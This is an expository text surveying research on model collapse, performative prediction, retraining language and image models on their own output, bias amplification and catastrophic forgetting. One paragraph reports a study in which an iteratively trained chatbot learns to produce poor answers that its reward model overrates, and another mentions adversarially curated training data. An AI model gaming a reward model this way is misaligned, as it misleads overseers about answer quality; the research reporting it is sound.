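Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and the user picks a favourite to enlarge. At least one public dataset consists of these favourites. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when a developer trains the next model only on the pictures users picked.

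They give each response $x$ a number $r(x)$ for its appeal, and assume that a user picks among the candidates with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. When there are many candidates, retraining turns the old probability $p_t(x)$ into

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \times \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ over the model's output}}$$

The average is the same for every response, so the odds between two styles change by a constant factor each round. Suppose a chatbot writes 10 per cent of its answers in a chatty style, which gives odds of 1 to 9, and the factor is 1.2. After 20 rounds the odds are

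$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.2^{20} \approx 4.26$$

and the chatty style's share is $4.26/5.26$, or about 81 per cent. A factor of 1.2 means that users who compare one chatty answer with one plain answer prefer the chatty one about 55 per cent of the time. Few people would notice so slight a preference in themselves.

If users see only two candidates at a time, they often get two plain answers and cannot express their preference for the chatty style. That style then reaches about 40 per cent after 20 rounds and takes about 40 rounds to reach 81 per cent.

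Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average appeal rises to the highest level available and that its variance falls to zero. The process is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences. That method normally penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. With many candidates, $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of that method with a penalty of $1/t$, so the penalty shrinks with every round. The process can improve a model, but only if what people pick is also accurate and useful.

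Selection can also skew something nobody is selecting for. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept the generated images that a classifier recognised most confidently, regardless of what they showed. Some kinds of object are easier to recognise than others, so the mixture became steadily more uneven. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the mixture stayed roughly even and the classifier's average confidence still rose.

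Fresh data also limits how far the chatty style takes over in the chatbot example. If a tenth of each round's data comes from people who use that style 10 per cent of the time, the style's share settles at about 51 per cent. If half of the data comes from them, the share settles at about 12 per cent. These figures apply when users choose honestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested malicious selection on images and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against it.

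### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general account of models that change what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that appears once the bank uses them. Retraining then means

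$$\theta_{t+1} = \text{the weights with the lowest expected loss on } D(\theta_t)$$

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit. The loss must be shaped like a bowl, and $\gamma$ is its least curvature. The constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change. Each round leaves at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of the previous distance to the stable point, so the weights approach that point if people react weakly enough to keep this ratio below 1.

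If users react strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every driver took whichever road was forecast to be clear.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees nothing if any of its conditions fails. The loss of a large neural network isn't shaped like a single bowl as a function of its weights, so the theorem doesn't show that a language model will settle down.

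Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful result that allows strong influence. Suppose clicks depend 10 per cent on an item's quality and 90 per cent on how highly the model ranks it. Retraining on the clicks gives

$$\text{new score} = 0.1 \times \text{quality} + 0.9 \times \text{old score}$$

The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 12 per cent of it remains after 20 rounds, and the scores eventually match the quality. Hardt shows that if the model's influence is stronger still, shrinking or rescaling the scores can recover the right ranking, but not the right values.

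The result requires some data that reflects quality regardless of what the model does. The basic policing urn has no such data, because an area without patrols produces no records. When residents' reports are added, the urn ranks the areas correctly but gets their shares wrong.

Hardt also applies the idea to language models, assuming unlimited data. If each round's training data is 10 per cent fresh and 90 per cent output from the latest model, an initial error halves in about seven rounds. If the developer also keeps all the old data, the error left after 100 rounds does not halve until about round 100,000. Keeping old data guards against drift, but it also makes an initial error very slow to correct.

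### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can converge smoothly to a stable point that is the worst model available. A developer who sees the updates shrink therefore can't conclude that the model is as good as it can be. They compare the stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense elsewhere.

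The proof uses a model with a single weight $\theta$. With one choice of numbers, the data is $z = 0.75\,\theta$ and the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$. Each retraining holds $z$ fixed and minimizes the loss by setting the weight to $z$, which multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75.

If $\theta$ starts at 1, the data is 0.75 and the loss is $-0.25$. Retraining gives $\theta = 0.75$, which lowers the loss on the existing data to about $-0.28$, so the update looks like an improvement. Once the developer deploys it, the data moves to about 0.56 and the loss rises to $-0.14$. This repeats every round as $\theta$ approaches 0, where the loss is 0. Any other weight would have a lower loss on the data it produced. A developer who tests each update only on the existing data would approve all of them.

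Minimising the loss after deployment can also favour an overconfident forecast. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias grows with the model's prediction. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a forecast of 77 per cent heads, and heads come up 77 per cent of the time. A forecast of 90 per cent has a lower average squared error, even though heads then come up only 80 per cent of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the coin were a borrower and heads meant default, the bank would lower its error by making the borrower more likely to default.

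### What these models leave out

The selection model assumes that people's tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes move towards whatever the model shows. Without fresh data, any item that starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and the users' tastes can then take over completely. In the paper's image experiment, users initially preferred aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, while in another run cats took over.

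Users' tastes moved only 1 per cent of the way across the gap each round in that experiment, so most of the effect probably came from ordinary selection. With 90 per cent real images, the mixture stayed close to even whichever preference users started with. The theorem that guarantees a single outcome allows far fewer synthetic images, only about one in ten billion at the strength of preference used in the experiment.

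Wei and colleagues also found that the choice of fresh data matters. They wanted each of four kinds of image to remain at least 8 per cent of the output. An even mixture of real images did not achieve this when it made up half the training data, but a mixture weighted towards those four kinds did when it made up only a third.

There is some evidence that users do change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the variety of concepts in people's messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, fell suddenly after releases of new GPT versions and stayed lower. That fits a loop between people and models, but the fall may also have happened because new versions attracted different users or tasks.

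The scoring system can change as well. Developers often train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and retrain it on the chatbot's latest output to find its mistakes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can backfire. The chatbot learns to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In the paper's tests, including one with a language model of about a billion weights, penalizing the chatbot's influence over the reward model prevented this.

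Most of this mathematics covers only one model at a time and assumes that the people who supply fresh data haven't picked up the model's habits. It also doesn't represent how a neural network shares weights between tasks.

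## Experiments that retrain models on their own text

Retraining experiments include factors that the mathematics leaves out, such as shared weights, imperfect training and the software that turns probabilities into words. In the basic version, researchers train a language model, have it write a new training set, train the next model on that set and repeat. Because every generation must write a full training set and train a model on it, researchers mostly use small models. The models described below have between 9 million and 7 billion weights.

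### The OPT-125m experiment

The experiment that made model collapse famous used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. Shumailov and colleagues trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate a new one, and repeated the process. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

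They chose the words by beam search, with five candidate texts at a time. Beam search leaves out unlikely text by design, so the output would have been narrower than Wikipedia even if the model had learned Wikipedia perfectly. But the blocks that the models continued always came from the real articles, so every generation's output still depended partly on real text.

The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the $N$ tokens that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

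$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept none of the original data, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. Elsewhere the paper gives 34 for the model trained on real articles, so the increase is more informative than the absolute values. When they mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each generation, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

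Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the 2023 version of the paper, perplexity rose, fell back and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's, so later models remained worse than the first but stopped deteriorating.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score text written by later models. The later models wrote more and more text that the first model could easily predict, which fits the loss of rare cases in the mathematics. But they also wrote a long tail of text that the first model would never have produced. In one example, the prompt is a passage about who built medieval church towers. The first model's continuation already contradicts itself, dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next model places a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and by the fifth generation the text is about something translated into more than 100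 languages.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether accumulating data protects neural networks as it protects linear regression. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated these stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic, but it served as a fixed starting point. Every generation started from newly initialised weights.

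The error on the original stories rose over the generations when each new set of stories replaced the last, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. Sampling at a low temperature sped up the damage from replacement. After eight rounds of replacement, the largest model was writing nonsense such as "Grandma's possibilitant".

Accumulation also gives later models more data, but this alone doesn't explain the benefit. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a purely synthetic set that grew just as fast, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

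A similar pattern appeared in a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, most of the increase in error came in the first synthetic round. The error stayed roughly constant for eight rounds when synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead.

The results for images were less reassuring. With replacement, a model trained on photographs of faces eventually produced essentially one face. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared and the error kept rising slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention that another group, using a different kind of image model and a much smaller dataset, saw rapid deterioration even with accumulation.

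The face generator of Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) also got worse before its error levelled off, even though its training data still included real faces. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues note in *FORTIFAI* (2025) that researchers have seen image generators, including diffusion models, lose variety over successive generations in loops that use only synthetic data.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming experiments are unrealistic because they discard old data after training each model, while developers keep theirs and add to it. Meta, for example, trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. In the simplest mathematical model, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions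 of models before noticing the loss of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rely on this estimate, and they expect rare cases to disappear, though they can't say how many or how quickly.

Their argument is convincing for the case they chose, in which a developer trains each large model from scratch on a growing collection of web text. They acknowledge that other settings may differ.

### A model that learns from its latest traffic

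An online learner may not keep its old data. Suppose CodeBot's developer updates it every few hours on the latest conversations and then discards them, perhaps to save money or protect users' privacy. Each batch then replaces the last, as in the experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues call unrealistic. CodeBot also starts each update from its previous weights, and as far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew in 2025, no developer had trained a frontier model that way.

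CodeBot has some protection because its traffic contains text that users wrote themselves. Its developer can add more protection through replay, which means mixing stored examples from earlier periods into each update. Replay works like accumulation if the developer stores enough data. The best data to store is text that people wrote before CodeBot could influence them.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues ran an experiment close to this situation without replay. They divided real text into six parts and trained a language model on the first. At each later stage, the latest model replaced everything in the training set with its own rewrite, including text it had already rewritten. The researchers then added one new part of human text and continued training the same model on the mixture. The human share fell from 100 per cent to 50, then 33, and finally about 17.

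They tried this on Wikipedia text with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Between the first and last stages, its score fell from 75 to 63 per cent on a grammar test and from 59 to 46 per cent on choosing sensible endings for everyday scenes. The researchers also had it choose between true and false continuations of the training text, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Its score on the oldest part dropped below 75 per cent between the first and second rewriting. But its score on the whole collection rose from 64 to 69 per cent, presumably because the model had by then seen all six parts. A developer who tracked only the overall score would have missed the loss of older knowledge.

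After training, the model gave noticeably higher probabilities to the tokens in its own text than to those in text it hadn't seen. The original Llama model showed no such difference. This shows a feedback loop in which the model mostly writes tokens that it rates as likely, and training on them makes them even more likely.

The researchers tried to weaken the loop by changing the loss function. Their version ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9, so the model learns only from less predictable tokens. With this loss, knowledge of the oldest part took about three stages to fall below 75 per cent. The final scores improved by less than three points on each test, so the change delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. Some of the damage may also have come from making ten passes through Wikipedia text at every stage, regardless of whether a person or a model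 wrote it.

Starting each generation from the previous one's weights doesn't always make matters worse. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained a model with 1.6 billion weights both this way and by starting afresh each time. After three generations, the two versions' output was about equally varied and predictable, and the version that carried its weights forward stayed level for two more generations.

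### Why some models collapse within three generations

Liu and Han mainly studied how quickly models decline. Mathematically, the decline should be slow when each generation has plenty of data, yet in some experiments models began repeating themselves endlessly within ten generations. In Liu and Han's own runs, a setting in the software that picks the words caused the repetition.

To pick the next token, this software draws a random number $q_v$ for every possible token $v$ and chooses the one with the largest value of

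$$\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the token's probability. With the right kind of random number, each token comes up exactly as often as its probability says. But the random numbers come from a generator whose starting value, called the seed, determines the whole sequence. If a researcher sets one seed for a batch of requests in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, every request gets the same random numbers.

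A token that happens to get a tiny $q_v$ at the twelfth position can then be chosen there in thousands of unrelated texts. Training on those texts raises the token's probability. If the researcher uses the same seed in the next generation, the token gets the same tiny $q_v$ and is chosen even more often.

Liu and Han had models continue 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, kept 2,100 of the results and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. When every request in every generation used the same seed, one model's share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, and a single phrase appeared in every text. The share ended at about 0.95 when each generation used a new shared seed, and stayed above 0.99 when each request had its own seed. Separate seeds for each request also prevented the rapid loss in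 all six other models where it had occurred.

Liu and Han gave each request its own seed in the third generation. This restored most of the variety, but the favoured phrase still appeared in 46 per cent of the texts because the preference for it was already in the model's weights.

Liu and Han also found signs of reused seeds in data from a published study of model collapse, whose co-authors include Schaeffer and Gerstgrasser. In one round of that study, three quarters of the training texts were ones that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't say that this changes the study's conclusions, and they didn't check which other reports of rapid collapse involved the same fault. Reused seeds can't explain the OPT-125m result, because ordinary beam search doesn't draw random numbers.

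Even with separate seeds, all eight models changed. Five drifted slowly, and after three generations the perplexity of their text, as measured by another model, had risen by between 33 and about 100 per cent. The other three became incoherent. Of these, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B was producing word salad by the second generation, and 93 per cent of its third-generation texts contained a long run of symbols. Its variety score stayed near 1 because nonsense rarely repeats. A software accident had therefore caused the fastest repetition in these runs, and removing it revealed incoherence, which the variety score couldn't detect.

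### Signs that come before the damage

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, looked for a measurement that would give developers early warning. The main candidate was the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples. The table shows results from two runs of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. One run trained it only on the model's own text, and the other mixed in 10 per cent real text.

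| Generation | Entropy, own text only | Perplexity, own text only | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the run without real text, perplexity improved for two generations while entropy was already falling. A developer who checked only perplexity would have approved both updates. By the tenth generation, perplexity was nearly seven times its starting value, but in the run with 10 per cent real text it was slightly lower than at the start.

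Zhang counts a halving of entropy as the warning sign, and a rise in perplexity to more than five times its lowest value as visible collapse. In five runs on TinyStories, the warning typically came at the fourth generation and the collapse at the sixth. In the GPT-2 runs, this threshold would have given one late warning and one false alarm. Without real text, entropy didn't halve until the fourth generation, when perplexity had already doubled from its low point. With real text, entropy halved by the second generation, but no collapse followed. Falling entropy is still a good reason to look more closely at a model.

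Zhang also built a controller that reduces the model's exposure to synthetic text when such signals worsen. It prevented collapse on TinyStories, but a fixed mixture with the same average exposure did slightly better, with a final perplexity of 10.9 against the controller's 11.9. Zhang had to run the controller to find that average, and argues that a developer wouldn't know it in advance. Still, the experiment gives little reason to prefer the controller to a cautious fixed mixture.

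The problem is easier to repair when it is caught early. In one TinyStories run, Zhang briefly retrained saved versions of the model with 0.5 per cent real text. The version from generation 2 recovered to a perplexity of 64, but the one from generation 8 only reached 124. With 10 per cent real text and four times as much training, every version recovered to between 37 and 41.

### Checking the text before training on it

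Developers can check a model's output and train only on what passes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that, for linear regression, whether this improves the next model depends on how much synthetic data there is, how selective the checker is and how biased it is.

Experimental evidence also suggests that an independent check can prevent some of the damage. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained two language models with 7 billion weights each for ten generations, using 50,000 passages per generation before filtering. They measured whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar grammar. For example, two sentences about one person handing something to another might both name the giver, then the object, then the recipient. Language with this pattern is easier to learn and to extend to new cases.

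Without a filter, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped after three generations would have concluded that self-training was improving the language. A similar rise and fall occurred when the researchers started from artificially regular text, so the rise wasn't only the result of cleaning up messy data.

They then had a separate model with 13 billion weights score each passage on whether a reader could find answers in it, whether its statements were consistent and whether its meaning survived summarising. Training on the top-scoring 70 per cent sustained the link between form and meaning, but training on a random 70 per cent did not, so the benefit came from the choice of passages and not from training on fewer of them. The scoring model belonged to the same family as one of the models it checked, so the researchers repeated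 the test with a scoring model from a different family and still found the effect. However, their measure concerns the structure of language, and a well-structured passage can still be false.

For code, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, found much less protection. They retrained four code models for five rounds, each time on 5,000 programs the current model had written. Some runs used every program. Others applied an outside check, which required either that a program compile or that it meet limits on length and repetition. In the rest, the model reviewed its own programs, based either on how predictable they were to the model or on whether it rated them good or bad. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a programming test, using the better-scoring version of each kind of review.

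| Model | At the start | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model lost a large part of its ability under every kind of review. Self-review worked best for three of the four models on this test. On a second programming test, two of the models did best with no review. Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification. However, their results don't show that the outside checks they tried are enough, or even consistently better than self-review.

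The outside checks were weak because none of them tested whether a program gave the right answer. For the Qwen model in the fifth round, the compile check raised the share of runnable training programs from 33 to 90 per cent, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. The comparison also favoured self-review, which kept the best quarter of 20,000 programs, while the compile check accepted 5,000 of about 5,600.

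Self-review can also fail. In the clearest case, the model's ratings of its own programs rose over the rounds of retraining while the programs got worse. Once a model gives everything it writes roughly the same rating, its reviews no longer filter the training data.

A check therefore has to be independent of the model and test the quality the developer wants to preserve. CodeBot's developer could run each program against tests that people wrote. That should filter out many incorrect programs, but it wouldn't preserve the variety of correct ones unless the developer also checked for variety.

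### Bias in retrained models

A model's stereotypes can grow stronger while its text remains fluent. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They trained it on 27,752 real biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions, and then had it write new ones.

The models generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so nearly half of the average text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, the prompt contained three real biographies, and the model wrote a whole new one. Each round's synthetic biographies replaced those from the previous round. In some runs, each round continued training the previous round's model, and in others, every round started again from the same model.

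To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies that it hadn't trained on and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. If $m_c$ and $w_c$ are the percentages of men and women in profession $c$ whom the model classified correctly, the equal-opportunity gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}(m_c - w_c)^2}$$

A gap of zero means the model did equally well for men and women in every profession. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as law and medicine.

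| Rounds after the first training | Human text only | Seeded, weights carried forward | Few-shot, weights carried forward | Seeded, fresh start | Few-shot, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
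| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU after round 4 (42.1 at round 0) | 34.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 | 39.3 | 39.4 |

With seeded generation and weights carried forward, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. The formula squares the differences, so a few professions can dominate the result. Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the rise in the squared gap. When choosing between attorney and paralegal, the model recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female attorneys by the fifth round, up from about 21 points. When choosing between nurse and physician, it recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, up from 9.

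With few-shot generation and weights carried forward, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned to about where it started. It may have narrowed because the model was getting worse at the task itself. By the fifth round, the model's accuracy on professions had fallen from 80 to 72 per cent, and it scored 24.6 per cent on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four options.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model's general performance declines much. They cite perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded runs with weights carried forward. But they measured perplexity on each round's training text, which was mostly the model's own writing, so the improvement shows only that this text had become easier to predict. Over the same five rounds, MMLU scores fell from 42 to 32, a large loss of general ability.

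The runs on human text help separate the two effects. After four further rounds on the same real biographies, the MMLU score had fallen to 34.6, almost as low as the 33.8 in the seeded runs, so most of that loss seems to come from training repeatedly on a narrow collection, whoever wrote it. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 on human text, so repetition alone doesn't explain the growing bias.

The best evidence for the researchers' claim comes from the runs that started afresh each round. After one seeded round, the gap rose to 17.5 while MMLU was still 42.2. After five rounds, the gap was about 18 or 19, and MMLU was 39.1 with seeded generation and 37.3 with few-shot generation. These runs also suggest that an online learner, which carries its weights forward, risks losing more general ability than a model that starts afresh each time, at least when the training data is this narrow.

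The results are noisy, so a rise or fall from one round to the next means little. In the main seeded runs, the difference for fashion models went from 7 points in men's favour to 21 in women's, then 24 in men's. Other tests of bias gave conflicting results in the same runs. One measure of gender stereotypes doubled, but on another the share of sentence pairs where the model preferred the stereotype rose from 58 to 61 per cent and ended at 56.

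Still, the pattern resembles the one Taori and Hashimoto found in their image classifier, which always chose the most likely label. Proskurina and colleagues sampled words at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words only slightly more likely, and most of their runs on synthetic text still ended with a wider gap. Because they ran the loop at only one temperature, it isn't clear how much of the amplification came from the sampling and how much from the training.

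## Experiments on narrow and noisy streams of data

A model can get worse without training on its own output. Proskurina and colleagues saw this happen when they repeatedly trained a model on the same real biographies. Much of the data a deployed model could learn from is also narrow, such as data from one afternoon's users or one company's code.

Developers usually detect overfitting by testing a model on examples they kept out of its training set, but a model that learns online has no fixed training set. If CodeBot's latest batch comes mostly from one bank, the examples held out from that batch also come mostly from the bank, so the usual test doesn't detect the overfitting. Overfitting in such a model means fitting the latest users, the latest task or a run of wrong labels while getting worse at everything else.

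### How big a step to take

Suppose CodeBot keeps an estimate $m$ of the share of programmers who want a comment above every function. Each response $x$ is 1 for yes or 0 for no, and CodeBot moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(x - m_{\text{old}})$$

If opinion changes, each response shrinks the remaining error by a factor of $1-\eta$, so a large step learns faster. But a large step also gives more weight to whoever answered last. If opinion is stable, the typical error of the estimate is

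$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single response. In the table, 60 per cent of all programmers want the comments, but everyone at the bank does. The last column starts from a correct estimate of 60 per cent.

| Step size | Responses needed to halve an error | Typical error from noise | Estimate after 100 responses from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
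| 0.5 | 1 | 28 points | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 11 points | 100% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 3.5 points | 85% |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1.1 points | 64% |

With the smallest step, the bank barely moves the estimate, but the estimate would respond just as slowly to a real change. Small steps also don't help with labels that are consistently wrong in one direction. If one programmer in ten clicks "yes" without reading the question, the estimate settles around 64 per cent whatever the step size.

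A large step can also overwrite other things a neural network has learned and stored in the same weights. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) tests an unusual learning method on a sequence of tasks with handwritten digits. Cutting the step size to a quarter reduced forgetting about as much as protecting old weights more strongly did, and the network still reached about 97 per cent accuracy on each new task. With the smaller step, its forgetting score was 0.13, compared with 0.995 for conventional training, which lost nearly everything. Most of that gap came from the method rather than the smaller step, since the method's score stayed below 0.3 at every setting.

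### Losing old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is easiest to see when the task changes abruptly. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks, with 500,000 training steps on each. When training switched from perpendicular to diagonal parking, two of the three learning methods quickly got much worse at perpendicular parking. The third method stored past attempts and kept training on them, and its performance held up as long as the store contained enough samples from the old tasks.

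Language models can forget more gradually. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested this with SEAL, the framework in which a model writes its own study material. They had a model with 7 billion weights write out the implications of a passage, then trained it on them. After training on a single passage, the model answered 47 per cent of questions correctly without seeing the text, up from 33 per cent before. They then trained it on one passage after another and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its performance on earlier passages declined gradually as it trained on more, but never collapsed completely. SEAL's training rewarded only what the model learned from each new passage and did nothing to preserve what it had learned from earlier ones, so the result is a baseline for later methods to improve on.

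How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on maths, chemistry or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Poor settings can make either method look bad, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between new skill and old ability that each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, performance on unrelated tests barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only by losing much more of the old ability.

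Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's. Suppose CodeBot solves a problem by method A 30 per cent of the time and by method B 10 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so the probabilities might become 74 per cent for A, 25 for B and 1 for failure. Supervised fine-tuning on a manual that always uses B might give 1, 98 and 1. Both models now succeed 99 per cent of the time, but the divergence is about 2.1 for the first and 3.2 for the second. The second model had to unlearn a method that worked.

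In a small image-recognition experiment, this divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured it. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the small setting, the researchers could calculate which set of fully correct labels was closest to the original model's answers, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The second experiment separated two features of reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own attempts and usually penalises failed ones. A version that only imitated the model's successful attempts caused about as little forgetting as the full method, but a method that penalised failures in data from other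 sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The reduced forgetting therefore seems to come from on-policy data, which the current model generates itself.

This is good news for a developer who updates a model from its own recent attempts, although the same data can also reinforce a bad habit. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on one task damages others. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this. A layer's weights respond much more strongly to some patterns of input than to others, and the strongest responses exceed what random weights would produce. When the researchers undid the changes involving these strongest responses, the network got worse at the new task and recovered some of its old ability. Learning the new task seems to change the same small part of the weights that the old ability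 depends on.

### An average that hides the damage

By late 2026, the claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting needed qualifying. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights, which handle both images and text, on one new subject area at a time. The average score on other tests stayed roughly flat. But the score on a test of counting objects in pictures fell by as much as 67 per cent, while science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs.

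An average can hide such a loss. If one test score falls by 60 per cent and five others rise by 12 per cent each, the average change is zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose reporting the average change over the $k$ worst-affected tests, starting with $k = 1$.

They suspect that earlier studies found little forgetting because the models' original training had already included similar tasks. The kind of model may also matter, since four text-only models in the same study forgot little. Reinforcement learning may still cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, for which the worst loss that Kumar and colleagues report is 79 per cent.

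### Losing the ability to learn

A model that trains for long enough may also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it shows up as poor performance on the newest task, right after the model has trained on it.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration. Its co-authors include Sutton, who considers catastrophic forgetting curable. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of 2,000 small tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images. It made 250 passes through the training images before moving on to a new pair.

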